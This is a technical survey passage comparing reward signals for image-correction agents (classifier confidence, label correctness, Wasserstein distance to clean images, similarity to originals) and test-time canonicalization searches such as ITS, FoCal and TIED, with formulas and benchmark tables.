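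### Confidence as a reward in other systems

Test-time adaptation methods such as TENT have the same weakness, because they lower the entropy of the classifier's predictions without knowing the labels. Take two classes and let $z$ be the gap between their logits, so that the first class has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy therefore pushes $z$ further in whatever direction it already points. For an image of a 7, this strengthens the right answer if the classifier already favours "7" and the mistake if it favours "1". This fits TENT's mixed record on corrupted images and matches the pattern in REST's experiment with mutual information.

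Developers of language models have also used confidence as a reward. Self-certainty and negative entropy, two such signals, both measure how concentrated the model's predictions are for each token it writes. Zhou and colleagues tested how well these signals rank answers to mathematics and science problems, using five recent open models. A correct answer had higher self-certainty than an incorrect answer to the same question 61.5% of the time. It had higher negative entropy only 53.2% of the time, and on two of the models the figure was almost exactly 50%, which is chance. Training with such rewards usually compares several answers to the same question, so the model would be learning from a very noisy signal.

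Some of the noise in certainty scores comes from the kind of text in the response. Digits, symbols and punctuation had higher certainty than ordinary words in all five models, so a response with more of them can score higher without being more accurate.

*CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) found a stronger version of this problem in image generation. A text-to-image generator learns to remove noise from pictures, so one can measure its confidence in its own picture by adding noise and checking how accurately it removes that noise. *CANDOR* compared pairs of pictures made from the same prompt. The picture that followed the prompt better had the higher confidence in 48% of pairs on a test of object arrangement and in 51% on a test of writing text, which is no better than chance. Confidence mostly measured how simple the picture was. Its correlation with complexity was about −0.75, because a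 plain background is easy to restore whether or not the user asked for it.

They then trained a generator with this confidence as its only reward. Its score for object arrangement fell from 0.687 to 0.474, and its score for text fell from 0.626 to 0.446. The pictures also got simpler, and their average file size dropped from 334 to 213 KiB on the first test and from 377 to 203 KiB on the second. However, a generator that another team had trained with the same kind of reward scored 0.692 for object arrangement and 0.626 for text, about the same as before training. So a reward with almost no information about correctness doesn't always do damage, and the effect depends on the details of the training.

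The alternative, CANDOR, measures how much the prompt helps the generator remove the noise. A plain background is easy to restore with or without the prompt, so it no longer adds to the reward. CANDOR ranked the better picture higher in 60% and 63% of pairs, and training on it raised the two scores to 0.706 and 0.704.

The near-chance figures don't apply to REST, because a generator's accuracy at removing noise is a different quantity from a classifier's largest class probability, and CANDOR compares separate pictures, not versions of one picture. But researchers can use the same method of checking before they train an agent on confidence. They can warp a few hundred labelled images, measure $W$, and see whether confidence follows some irrelevant property, such as how narrow or small the digit has become.

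Confidence does help language models when it only adjusts a vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues had models answer each question several times and weighted each answer by its confidence. With the best of their four scores, 10 weighted answers were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones on average. Zhou and colleagues used confidence early in a response to decide how many responses to generate, and confidence near the end to weight the votes. Compared with a plain majority vote over 256 responses, this raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% and generated 82.4% less text. In a vote, several moderately confident correct answers can outweigh one confident mistake, but a system that simply picks the most confident version will choose the mistake.

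### Agreement as a better sign

The success of voting suggests checking whether the classifier gives the same answer when the picture changes slightly. It should still read an upright 3 as a 3 after a 5-degree turn in either direction. If it mistakes a 3 for a 7 only at one particular angle, the same small turns should change its answer.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, tested this idea on frozen classifiers using only their outputs. They classified each picture and five altered copies: one flipped, one blurred, one turned grey, one with more contrast and one brighter. They then trained a small network on labelled examples to predict from all six outputs whether the original answer was right. On STL-10, confidence alone ranked a correctly classified picture above a misclassified one 80.7% of the time, and the small network did so 84.6%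 of the time. With only the original picture's output, the network did so 81.3% of the time, so most of the gain came from the altered copies.

Measuring only how much the output changed was no better than using confidence, scoring 80.9% for the flip and less for every other alteration. The useful information was in the whole pattern of outputs, and learning to use that pattern requires labels. The gain was also smaller on ImageNet, where adding the altered copies raised the figure from 86.6% to 87.5%. These comparisons are between different pictures, so they don't show that agreement would rank versions of one picture better than confidence does.

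Results from language models provide some support. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), agreement among repeated answers and the model's stated confidence had similar calibration errors (0.043 and 0.036), but agreement was more than twice as good at separating questions with different chances of a correct answer.

The most natural use in REST would be in the stopping rule, where the program could accept a warped digit only if the classifier gives the same class for two or three slightly different versions. This would need a few extra queries per step and would catch some unstable mistakes. It would miss a 6 that has been turned into a 9, because the classifier would still label a clear 9 as a 9 after a small rotation.

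Agreement would be riskier as a reward. Mutual information also measures agreement, but between 30 versions of the classifier instead of several versions of the picture, and the agent learned nothing useful from it on the hardest digits. Rewarding agreement would give the agent an incentive to find wrong answers that stay the same across versions. Rewards that don't use the classifier's output, such as a Wasserstein distance between corrected and undistorted images, at least remove the incentive to make the classifier certain of a wrong class.

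## What can the agent be rewarded for instead of confidence?

Instead of rewarding confidence, a designer can reward the agent for getting the classifier to predict the right label, making a batch of images look more like clean ones, or restoring an image to its undistorted original. These rewards require data that a confidence reward doesn't need.

### Getting the label right

REST's reward already uses the correct label, through the probability assigned to it. Tran and colleagues use the label more directly, by rewarding their agent for naming the correct class. The agent can flip or rotate the image repeatedly before it answers. With $k$ classes, a right answer earns $k-1$, a wrong answer earns −1, and a flip or rotation earns nothing.

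If the agent has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

$$p(k-1) - (1-p) = pk - 1$$

With ten classes, a blind guess is right one time in ten and earns 0 on average. Tran and colleagues rejected the simpler scheme of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one because it didn't work well with more than two classes. Under that scheme, a blind guess among ten classes would earn −0.8 on average and another rotation would earn 0, so an untrained agent would probably learn to put off answering.

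The agent learns by Q-learning. A network outputs a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total reward the agent will get if it takes that action now and the best actions afterwards. Training moves the Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $s'$ the next state, here the transformed image. Suppose the best answer for a tilted digit has a Q-value of 5, and the best answer for the same digit after an 8-degree turn has a Q-value of 8. The turn itself earns nothing, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its target is 7.92. This is more than 5, so the agent learns to turn the digit before answering.

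Tran and colleagues tested this on four image datasets, including one of cat and dog photographs. They distorted half of the test images with random sequences of flips and rotations. The table compares their simplest network as an ordinary classifier with the same network trained as an agent.

| Collection | Undistorted, ordinary | Undistorted, agent | Half distorted, ordinary | Half distorted, agent |
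|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.26% | 99.15% | 74.42% | 97.72% |
| SVHN | 94.29% | 95.07% | 69.91% | 86.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.18% | 74.42% | 50.99% | 70.06% |
| Cats and dogs | 74.61% | 80.35% | 66.87% | 75.74% |

The agent and the classifier here are one network, so the large gains on distorted images don't show how much an agent could help a frozen classifier. That network was trained on many flipped and rotated images with their correct labels. Ordinary data augmentation would have given a classifier the same training, but Tran and colleagues report no comparison with it.

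Another of their experiments suggests that much of the gain came from this practice. They trained the agent's network further as an ordinary classifier, on images that the agent had transformed. The resulting network seems to classify test images without flipping or rotating them first, yet it kept between a third and nine tenths of the agent's gain on MNIST and CIFAR-10, depending on the network design.

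The reward itself would work with a frozen classifier. The agent would need a single stop action that sends the current image to the classifier, and its reward would depend on whether the classifier's answer was right. Unlike REST, this agent could learn from a service that returns only the predicted class. The feedback would be coarser, though, because a warp that helps without changing the predicted class earns no reward until the agent completes the correction.

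### Moving a batch closer to clean images

SuperStAR, built by Lin and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, uses neither labels nor the classifier's output in its reward. It relies on their observation that natural distortions persist. If snow spoils one frame from a camera, it will probably spoil the next frames too, so the system has time to collect a batch and find a correction that suits all of it.

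The reward measures how far the batch is from a reference set of clean images, using the Wasserstein distance. To compute it, one matches the images in one set with those in the other so that the total movement needed to turn one set into the other is as small as possible. The general definition is

$$W_p(\mu,\nu) = \left[\inf_{\gamma}\int \|x-y\|^p \, d\gamma(x,y)\right]^{1/p}$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of matching the distribution $\mu$ with the distribution $\nu$. As an invented example, describe each picture by its brightness alone. Three clean pictures have brightness 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and three overexposed ones have 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The best matching moves each picture by 0.2, so the distance is 0.2. Darkening the overexposed pictures by 0.15 reduces the distance to 0.05. The two sets can show entirely different scenes.

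Real pictures have thousands of pixels, and estimating the distance accurately in that many dimensions takes a very large sample. Lin and colleagues therefore convert each picture to greyscale and project it onto 5,000 numbers using a random matrix with orthonormal rows (at right angles to each other and of length 1). This projection can shrink the distance between two sets but never increase it, so it might hide a real improvement. It still keeps two distances in the right order if the larger one shrinks by no more than the smaller one.

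The three statistics in the agent's state (brightness, standard deviation and entropy) come from a wavelet transform of the grey images. *Take Me Home* (Lin, Jang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, lists the agent's eight actions. Four remove noise, three adjust contrast by spreading out the brightness values within small tiles of the picture, and one does nothing. Lin and colleagues made every action weak so that no single mistake ruins the images and the agent can repeat an action if the noise is heavy.

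The agent trained for about 1,600 episodes on two surrogate corruptions. One adds random noise, and the other brightens the image by gamma correction, which changes pixel values along a curve. On the three statistics, batches with noise clustered with the surrogate noise, while those with changed brightness, contrast or colour saturation clustered with the gamma correction. This suggests that the agent's skill can transfer to related corruptions.

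### A penalty that seems to point the wrong way

Some edits could reduce the distance by destroying the content of the pictures. To discourage this, Lin and colleagues add a term based on structural similarity (SSIM), a score that is 1 for identical pictures and lower for pictures that differ. It compares the edited images with the corrupted ones that the agent started from. With their settings, the reward is

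$$R = -W + 20\,L_S, \qquad L_S = \begin{cases}\log(1-\text{SSIM}) & \text{if SSIM} < 0.994\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

As printed, this penalizes small edits the most. The right-hand column shows what $\log(\text{SSIM})$ would give instead.

| SSIM | Term as printed | Term with $\log(\text{SSIM})$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −92.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | −46.1 | −2.1 |
| 0.5 | −13.9 | −13.9 |
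| 0.1 | −2.1 | −46.1 |

The formula is the same in the preprint and the published version. It may be a misprint, since the text around it describes the opposite behaviour, but the paper alone doesn't show which formula the program used. If the program used the printed formula, the reward strongly favoured either leaving the images almost unchanged or changing them drastically.

Even with the sign of the effect reversed, the penalty term would discourage thorough corrections, because removing heavy noise necessarily makes a picture less similar to the noisy version.

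### Does a smaller distance mean fewer errors?

Lin and colleagues support their approach with a theorem, but the theorem is about a different distance. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of images. Let $A$ be the set of images that the classifier gets wrong, $D$ the distribution of clean images and $D'$ that of the corrected ones. Then

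$$\text{err}(D') - \text{err}(D) = D'(A) - D(A) \le d_{TV}(D, D')$$

so the extra errors on corrected images can't exceed the total variation distance. (The printed proof takes another route, through an integral that always equals zero, but the bound is correct.)

The agent's reward, however, uses the Wasserstein distance, which can be small even when the total variation distance is large. Suppose every clean picture has a brightness of 0.500 and every corrected picture has a brightness of 0.501. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.001, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because no brightness value occurs in both distributions. If the classifier changes its answer between 0.500 and 0.501, it could classify every clean picture correctly and still get every corrected picture wrong.

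Because pixel values are bounded, a small total variation distance does imply a small Wasserstein distance. Reducing the Wasserstein distance is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for bringing the two distributions together in the theorem's sense.

Total variation would not work as the reward. Two finite sets of different photographs usually have no picture in common, so their total variation distance is 1 before and after every correction, and the agent would learn nothing. Lin and colleagues give this as a reason in the preprint to prefer the Wasserstein distance.

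A guarantee for the Wasserstein distance would need an extra assumption about the classifier. If the classifier's error probability changed by at most $L$ per unit of distance between images, its error rate would rise by at most $L \times W_1$. But image classifiers can change their answer after a very small change in the pixels, so $L$ could be too large for the bound to be useful.

Lin and colleagues test the link between distance and accuracy experimentally. They call a batch operable if, across a set of transformations, the classifier's accuracy rises as the distance falls. This criterion evaluates the distance much as $W$, the ranking probability in the discussion of confidence, evaluates confidence.

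A system in use can't measure accuracy, so Lin and colleagues trained a decision tree, the operability classifier, to predict from the three statistics whether a batch is operable. They trained it on six surrogate corruptions, each of which raises or lowers one of the statistics. Training requires labelled images, though the accuracies can come from a different classifier. On new surrogate images, the tree ranked an operable case above an inoperable one about 80% of the time for ImageNet and 73% for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

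The tree rejected 80% of images with defocus blur but almost none with added noise. One likely reason is that blur removes fine detail, which matters to the classifier but contributes little to the distance between pixels. The tree also accepted more than 99% of snowy images, the ones SuperStAR harmed most.

### When SuperStAR stops, and what it gains

SuperStAR applies at most five actions, stopping earlier if the tree classifies the batch as inoperable. It also remeasures the distance after each action and stops if the distance has fallen by at least 10% from the start or the latest action reduced it by less than 0.5%.

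When either distance rule applies, the printed procedure returns the list of chosen actions without the latest one. This makes sense if that action achieved nothing, but the procedure also discards an action that worked very well. If one contrast adjustment cut the distance from 100 to 88, the procedure would stop and leave the images as they were.

Something similar happened with foggy pictures. SuperStAR first chose a contrast adjustment, which can raise accuracy by 4.15 percentage points on one of the classifiers, but a stopping rule ended the process after that action and the system left the pictures unchanged. Lin and colleagues suggest using larger batches to estimate the distance more accurately. They don't say which rule applied, though, and if the distance fell by more than 10%, the discarded action would explain the unchanged pictures equally well.

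The main test used ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 19 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. The classifier was a ResNet-50, trained either normally or with AugMix, which augments the data by mixing several altered copies of each training image. The accuracies below are averages over the five levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | With SuperStAR | AugMix training | With SuperStAR |
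|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.52% | 74.52% | 75.94% | 75.94% |
| Shot noise | 28.61% | 42.81% | 41.78% | 50.93% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.11% | 43.44% | 41.90% | 50.87% |
| Contrast | 35.56% | 37.69% | 48.96% | 49.85% |
| Snow | 30.51% | 29.28% | 37.89% | 36.85% |
| Fog | 42.79% | 42.79% | 44.97% | 44.97% |
| Defocus blur | 35.21% | 35.21% | 44.48% | 44.48% |

The largest gain is 14.21 points on shot noise, the grain that appears when a camera collects too little light. This recovers about 31% of the lost accuracy. For the classifier with ordinary training, accuracy rose on seven kinds of corruption, fell slightly on three and didn't change on nine. The average gain over all 19 is about 2.8 points.

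On noisy images, retraining with AugMix alone helps about as much as SuperStAR, and combining the two works better than either, so someone who can retrain the classifier still has a reason to add SuperStAR. Accuracy on undistorted images didn't fall, because SuperStAR took no action on them.

The agent also worked on some combinations of distortions it hadn't trained on. It raised accuracy by up to 9.81 points on pictures with both noise and changed brightness, but it barely helped when the combination included a change of contrast.

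Lin and colleagues then used the same agent on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, retraining only the decision tree and changing a stopping threshold. The largest gain in accuracy was 8.25 percentage points. The largest loss was 3.64 points, from 79.72% to 76.08%, on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

The classifier in that case had trained with noisy images. Without correction, the noise lowered its accuracy by less than 2 points, so the agent could improve little and probably removed useful detail. Lin and colleagues attribute the problem to the decision tree accepting these images. A more basic cause is that SuperStAR never queries the classifier it serves, so it cannot detect that the classifier already handles the noise well. For the same reason, one correction can serve many classifiers without querying any of them.

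SuperStAR also needs to wait for enough images with the same problem. If half the images in a batch were noisy and half were clean, it would treat them all alike. An out-of-distribution score, such as the one Lindner and colleagues use in their search, works on one image at a time.

Lin and colleagues also consider a reward that estimates the classifier's accuracy without labels. Across many classifiers, accuracy on distorted images rises linearly with accuracy on ordinary ones. The rate at which pairs of classifiers agree often follows a similar line, and agreement can be measured without labels. Comparing agreement on the two kinds of images therefore gives an estimate of accuracy on the distorted ones. This reward would be closer to the real goal, but it requires running several classifiers, and Lin and colleagues chose the simpler distance.

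### Restoring the clean original

If the designer has an undistorted copy of each training image, the reward can depend on how closely the corrected image matches that copy. *Robust-U1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with BAGEL, a multimodal model that can answer questions about images and generate new ones. BAGEL redraws the whole image instead of choosing from a list of edits.

The model first trains on 750,000 pairs of corrupted and clean images, and reinforcement learning then improves its restorations. The model generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. The state is the partly finished picture, the corrupted input, and an instruction to restore it. Each action is the next denoising step, and the reward comes once the picture is finished.

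For each corrupted picture, the model produces a group of restorations. Training makes restorations that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely, so no separate critic network is needed. A penalty for moving too far from the earlier model makes the model less likely to exploit flaws in the reward.

One part of the reward is SSIM, this time between the restored picture and the clean original. Leaving out some small constants, its value for one patch of the picture is

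$$\frac{2\mu_r\mu_o}{\mu_r^2+\mu_o^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_r\sigma_o}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_o^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{ro}}{\sigma_r\sigma_o}$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\sigma_{ro}$ the covariance, with $r$ for the restored patch and $o$ for the original. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern. If the restored patch is half as bright as the original, has the same contrast and has a correlation of 0.9 with it, the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.72.

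The other part compares meaning. A small frozen version of CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the reward is

$$e^{-5(1-\text{Sim})}$$

where Sim is the cosine similarity between the two lists. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0.61 for a similarity of 0.9, and 0.22 for 0.7. A restoration that looks sharp but shows the wrong object should therefore score badly.

In the last stage, the model learns to answer questions from both the corrupted and the restored picture. Tang and colleagues tested it on R-Bench, a set of questions and captioning tasks about corrupted pictures.

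| Training | R-Bench score |
|---|---|
| BAGEL without further training | 0.5770 |
| Restoration from pairs | 0.5974 |
| Restoration from pairs, then reinforcement learning | 0.6623 |
| Reasoning only | 0.6199 |
| All stages | 0.7398 |

Reinforcement learning adds about 0.065 to the score in this comparison. The gain is roughly twice as large in another of the paper's comparisons, but the models with reinforcement learning there also seem to have had the reasoning stage. Dropping either part of the reward lowered the full model's score only slightly, to 0.7257 without SSIM and 0.7236 without CLIP. On the most heavily corrupted multiple-choice questions, dropping CLIP had a larger effect, lowering the score from 0.6768 to 0.6220.

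A closer match to the original pixels was a poor predictor of usefulness. Training on pairs raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, from 14.4 to 20.9 decibels but improved the R-Bench score by only 0.02. Reinforcement learning then added 0.6 decibels but improved the R-Bench score three times as much as training on pairs had.

Restoring every picture did not lower the score on clean ones, which was 0.7821 without restoration and 0.7865 with it. The greater danger is that the model invents detail. Tang and colleagues give the example of an unreadable number plate that the model restores as a sharp but made-up number. To measure this risk, they compared the model's answers on restored pictures with its answers on the clean originals. Restoration turned a right answer into a wrong one in 4.1% of cases after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.2% before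 it.

Robust-U1 doesn't show that this reward would help a frozen classifier, because the last stage retrains the part of the model that interprets images. In the closest test, Tang and colleagues put four existing restoration programs in front of an unchanged multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The best combination scored only 0.5511. The comparison omits Qwen's score without a restorer, so it isn't clear whether the restorers helped.

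Training took 2,144 GPU-hours, including 160 for reinforcement learning, whereas REST's agent trained in minutes. Each answer takes 55 seconds instead of 1.8. If the system restores only the pictures in which it detects corruption, the average time falls to 24.6 seconds and the score falls to 0.7082.

Tang and colleagues also tried a reward that needs no clean originals. It uses CLIP to measure how well the restored picture matches a caption of the image. Training with this reward scored 0.6233, better than the 0.5974 for training on pairs alone but far below the full system. Some of the shortfall may come from the reasoning stage, since they don't say whether this version included it.

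A similarity reward could train an agent like REST's, because a designer who makes the training images by warping clean digits has the originals to compare against. But MNIST strokes are only a few pixels wide, so moving a digit from 6 pixels off-centre to 4 may hardly increase its overlap with the original. The agent would then get little reward for a useful step. The true-label probability can reward such partial progress, because the classifier may recognize a digit before it is exactly in place.

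### What each signal requires

| Reward | Needed for training | Needed in use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Labelled distorted images | One image | No credit for partial progress |
| Distance from clean data | A clean reference set and surrogate corruptions, plus labels for the operability classifier | The reference set and a batch under one persistent distortion | Distance may not follow accuracy |
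| Similarity to the original | Pairs of distorted and clean images | One image | May reward pixel details that don't help |

For the plate reader, the probability of the true label is still the most natural reward. A designer who creates the distortions already has the labels, and a person can often label real photographs of crumpled plates by typing in the characters.

Distance from clean data works poorly as a reward when plates are crumpled, because each one bends differently and a batch has no common distortion. It works better for problems with the camera or the light. A noisy sensor, for example, affects every plate in the same way for hours, so the system can collect a batch and correct it without labels for the new pictures.

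## Is a learned agent needed, or will a search over transformations do?

REST's agent trains on thousands of distorted images before use. A search skips this training. For each new image, it tries many warps, scores every version, and gives the best-scoring one to the classifier, a method researchers call test-time canonicalization. No labels are available at that point, so the result depends on how well the score ranks versions of the same image.

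### What canonicalization guarantees

Take a set of warps $G$ in which any two warps combine into a third and every warp has an inverse, such as the set of all rotations. Mathematicians call this a group. The versions of a picture $x$ that the group can produce form the orbit of $x$, written $Gx$. Lindner and colleagues define canonicalization as a function $h$ that returns one member of the orbit, and always the same one:

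$$h(x) \in Gx, \qquad h(g\cdot x) = h(x)\ \text{ for every } g \in G$$

To build such a function, choose a score $E$ and return the version with the lowest score:

$$h(x) = g^*\cdot x, \qquad g^* = \arg\min_{g\in G} E(g\cdot x)$$

This works because tilting a picture doesn't change its orbit, the set of images that rotating it can produce. An upright 7 and a 7 tilted by 40 degrees can be rotated into the same images, so a search from either one compares the same candidates. If a single image has the lowest score, both searches return it, and the classifier gives the same answer for both, even if it classifies tilted digits poorly without the search.

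The answer can still be wrong. Suppose the score is the brightness of the top half of the picture. A 7 has most of its ink at the top, so a search for the lowest score would turn every 7 upside down, and the classifier would misread all of them in the same way. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for high accuracy: at least one version must resemble familiar images, such versions must have lower scores than the rest, and the classifier must do best on them. Even these conditions don't rule out turning a 6 into a 9, since both look familiar.

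If two versions tie for the lowest score, the search may return either. This is harmless when the picture is symmetric, like a circle, because the tied versions are the same image, but it matters when one version looks like a 6 and the other like a 9.

Real searches also fall short of the definition because they try a limited number of warps within a limited range. If a digit starts upright, a search from −60 to 60 degrees covers those tilts. If it starts at 50 degrees, the same search covers −10 to 110 and may return a different result. A search can span the full circle of rotations, but scaling has no natural limit, so someone has to set one.

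### Undoing one kind of warp at a time

Schmidt and Stober (2024), in *Tilt your Head*, introduced inverse transformation search (ITS), which scores versions with the frozen classifier itself. Their starting point is the energy of the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The tilted 7, with logits of 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5, has an energy of −3.37. The upright one, with logits of 1.5, 4.0 and 0.5, has an energy of −4.11, so the search chooses it because lower energy is better. Unlike confidence, energy changes when all the logits fall by the same amount, so it can help identify a picture that matches no class well.

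Energy has low points in the wrong places, too. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier became more certain about clothes turned by 90 degrees, and about pictures enlarged until they were blocks of pixels or shrunk until they nearly vanished. Schmidt and Stober therefore average the energy over repeated runs with dropout, smooth it across neighbouring warps, and look for a peak instead of a high value. If $c_i$ is the smoothed negative energy of version $i$, their score is proportional to

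$$2c_i - c_{i-1} - c_{i+1}$$

A peak with values 4, 9, 4 scores 10. If the values climb to the edge of the range, as in 8, 9, the program repeats the last value beyond the edge, and the 9 scores only 1. A digit that keeps gaining certainty as it shrinks out of sight no longer wins. (The printed formula omits the negation, which would select the least familiar versions, so this is probably a slip in the notation.)

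The search itself goes through the warps in order:

1. Try 17 evenly spaced rotations and score each version.
2. Keep the best few, with at most one for each predicted class. Otherwise a 5 that looks like a 9 when rotated could fill the list with 9s.
3. Try 17 scalings of each survivor, and again keep the best few.
4. Do the same with shears, and classify the best version.

With three survivors, this takes 17 + 51 + 51 = 119 versions, compared with 4,913 for every combination. But the search must choose a rotation while the picture is still sheared, and there may be no rotation that looks right at that stage.

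Schmidt and Stober tested ITS on images with rotations of any angle and moderate scaling and shear. All the networks had been trained only on ordinary images.

| Collection | Classifier alone | Spatial transformer | ITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST without 9s | 50.15% | 49.78% | 88.89% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25.91% | 24.51% | 38.47% |
| Traffic signs | 32.01% | 31.46% | 66.44% |

The gains on digits and signs are large, but the spatial transformer was bound to do badly because it had hardly any rotated images to learn from. The digit test also avoids the most dangerous confusion, between 6 and 9, by leaving out the 9s, which a license plate reader can't do.

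Giving the search more freedom lowered accuracy on SI-Score, which contains objects cut out of ImageNet photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. When the objects varied in position and ITS could shift the picture, a vision transformer's accuracy fell from 33.3% to 29.7%. The search can centre and enlarge the wrong thing. In one example, a slice of pizza in front of a lake, the leading interpretation was "lakeside", and the interpretation that began as "pizza" ended as "drilling platform".

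### Scoring with other models

Singhal and colleagues take the score from large models that have already learned what photographs usually look like. Their method, FoCal, generates versions of a picture and ranks them with CLIP, Stable Diffusion (an image generator) or both. CLIP compares the picture with a text for each class and returns a similarity $s_k$. The first part of the score is

$$E_{\text{CLIP}} = \operatorname{mean}_k s_k - 0.5\,\max_k s_k$$

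Suppose a photograph of a dog has a mean similarity of 0.15 and a maximum of 0.30 when upright, and 0.16 and 0.24 when it lies on its side. The scores are 0 and 0.04, so the upright version wins. The second part comes from adding noise to the picture and measuring how well Stable Diffusion predicts that noise:

$$E_{\text{diff}} = \text{average of } \|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon\|^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise and $\hat\epsilon$ the prediction. The CANDOR study found that a similar measure mostly reflected how simple a picture was. That should matter less for rotations, which barely change the complexity of a picture, than for zooming out.

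CLIP and Stable Diffusion make different mistakes. In one test of finding a picture's orientation, CLIP alone was right 68.9% of the time, Stable Diffusion alone 82.7%, and both together 89.5%.

For rotations, FoCal tries eight angles. When the range of edits is continuous, it uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next edit. The frozen classifier only needs to run on the best-scoring image, so a black-box classifier needs only one query.

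The table below gives the results on ImageNet with the CLIP score alone. The last column gives the accuracy after undoing each image's rotation exactly.

| Classifier | Upright, alone | Upright, FoCal | Rotated, alone | Rotated, FoCal | Rotated, exact inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
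| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

Applying the exact inverse of each rotation shows the most accuracy any method could recover, a comparison the REST experiments lack. The ResNet-50 loses about 2.5 points that no method can restore, because rotation cuts off the image's corners. FoCal recovers 61% of the remaining loss, but it lowers the same classifier's accuracy by 8.9 points on images that were already upright.

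FoCal can handle changes that no affine warp describes. It raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9 points on pictures with a colour cast and by 4.1 points on pictures with altered contrast. For objects photographed from an awkward angle, it uses another program to build a 3D model from the photo, renders 60 views and keeps the best. Accuracy rose from 12% to 62% on the worst viewpoints but fell on some good ones. The 3D program fills in the sides the photo doesn't show, so this edit has no exact inverse.

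### Sampling warps by diffusion

A score computed by a neural network usually has many small dips, and a search that only moves downhill stops in the first one. Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*, treat the unknown warp $g$ as a random quantity. Given the distorted picture $\tilde x$, they assign it a probability

$$p(g \mid \tilde x) \propto e^{-E(g^{-1}\cdot \tilde x)}$$

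so a warp is probable if undoing it gives a picture with low energy. (The full formula has a factor for how the warp changes volumes, which they drop in practice.) Their method, TIED, draws warps from this distribution in much the same way as an image generator draws pictures:

1. Start from a random warp.
2. Try a few random variations of it, and compute the energy and its gradient for each.
3. Move the warp in the direction that lowers the energy, giving more weight to the variations with low energy, and add some noise.
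4. Repeat for 50 steps, with smaller variations and less noise each time.

The large variations at the start smooth over small dips in the energy, and the small variations at the end refine the result. TIED runs this process 64 times per image and keeps the result with the lowest energy, so it is a search for the minimum energy.

Kim, Kaba and colleagues compared TIED with earlier methods on MNIST digits distorted by affine warps and by perspective warps, like the one seen when a plate is photographed from one side. They used two energies, one from the classifier's logits and one from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct clean digits and does this poorly for unfamiliar images. LieLAC, an earlier method, follows the gradient from many starting points.

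| Method | Affine, autoencoder | Affine, logits | Perspective, autoencoder | Perspective, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.48% | 55.48% | 87.95% | 87.95% |
| ITS | 45.97% | 67.18% | not applicable | not applicable |
| FoCal's search | 86.38% | 66.97% | 89.69% | 86.45% |
| LieLAC | 94.38% | 73.79% | 97.39% | 85.93% |
| TIED | 96.95% | 82.64% | 97.43% | 89.84% |

TIED was the most accurate in every column, but the choice of energy mattered at least as much as the choice of search. On affine warps, replacing the logits with the autoencoder raised accuracy by 14 points for TIED and 21 for LieLAC. With the logits, two methods made the perspective digits harder for the classifier to recognise. The FoCal row tests only its Bayesian optimisation, without CLIP or Stable Diffusion, so it is weak evidence about FoCal as a whole.

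### About twenty scores

Most earlier searches used scores computed from logits. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that any out-of-distribution score would also work, because the goal of the search is to find the version of the image most like the training data. They compared about twenty scores from four families.

| Family | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | How large or how concentrated the outputs are | Mostly outputs only |
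| Adjusted activations | The same, after trimming unusual values inside the network | Access to inner layers |
| Class prototypes | Distance to the average features of a class | Inner layers and training images |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the most similar training images | The same |

Features are the numbers that an inner layer computes from a picture. If $\phi(x)$ stands for them, a nearest-neighbour score is

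$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big(\phi(x), \phi(x_i)\big)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the $k$ training images with the closest features and $d$ is a distance. One variant, PC-kNN, only considers training images of the class that the classifier predicts.

Distance-based scores did best on all four main collections. A nearest-neighbour score was best on MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and ModelNet10 (3D shapes), and a prototype score was best on TU Berlin (sketches).

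The clearest comparison used SI-Score's rotated objects and a ResNet-50. Both searches tried 17 evenly spaced rotations, so only the score differed.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 48.0% |
| Search by logit energy | 48.3% |
| Average over 16 rotations | 54.9% |
| Search by distance to training features | 60.7% |

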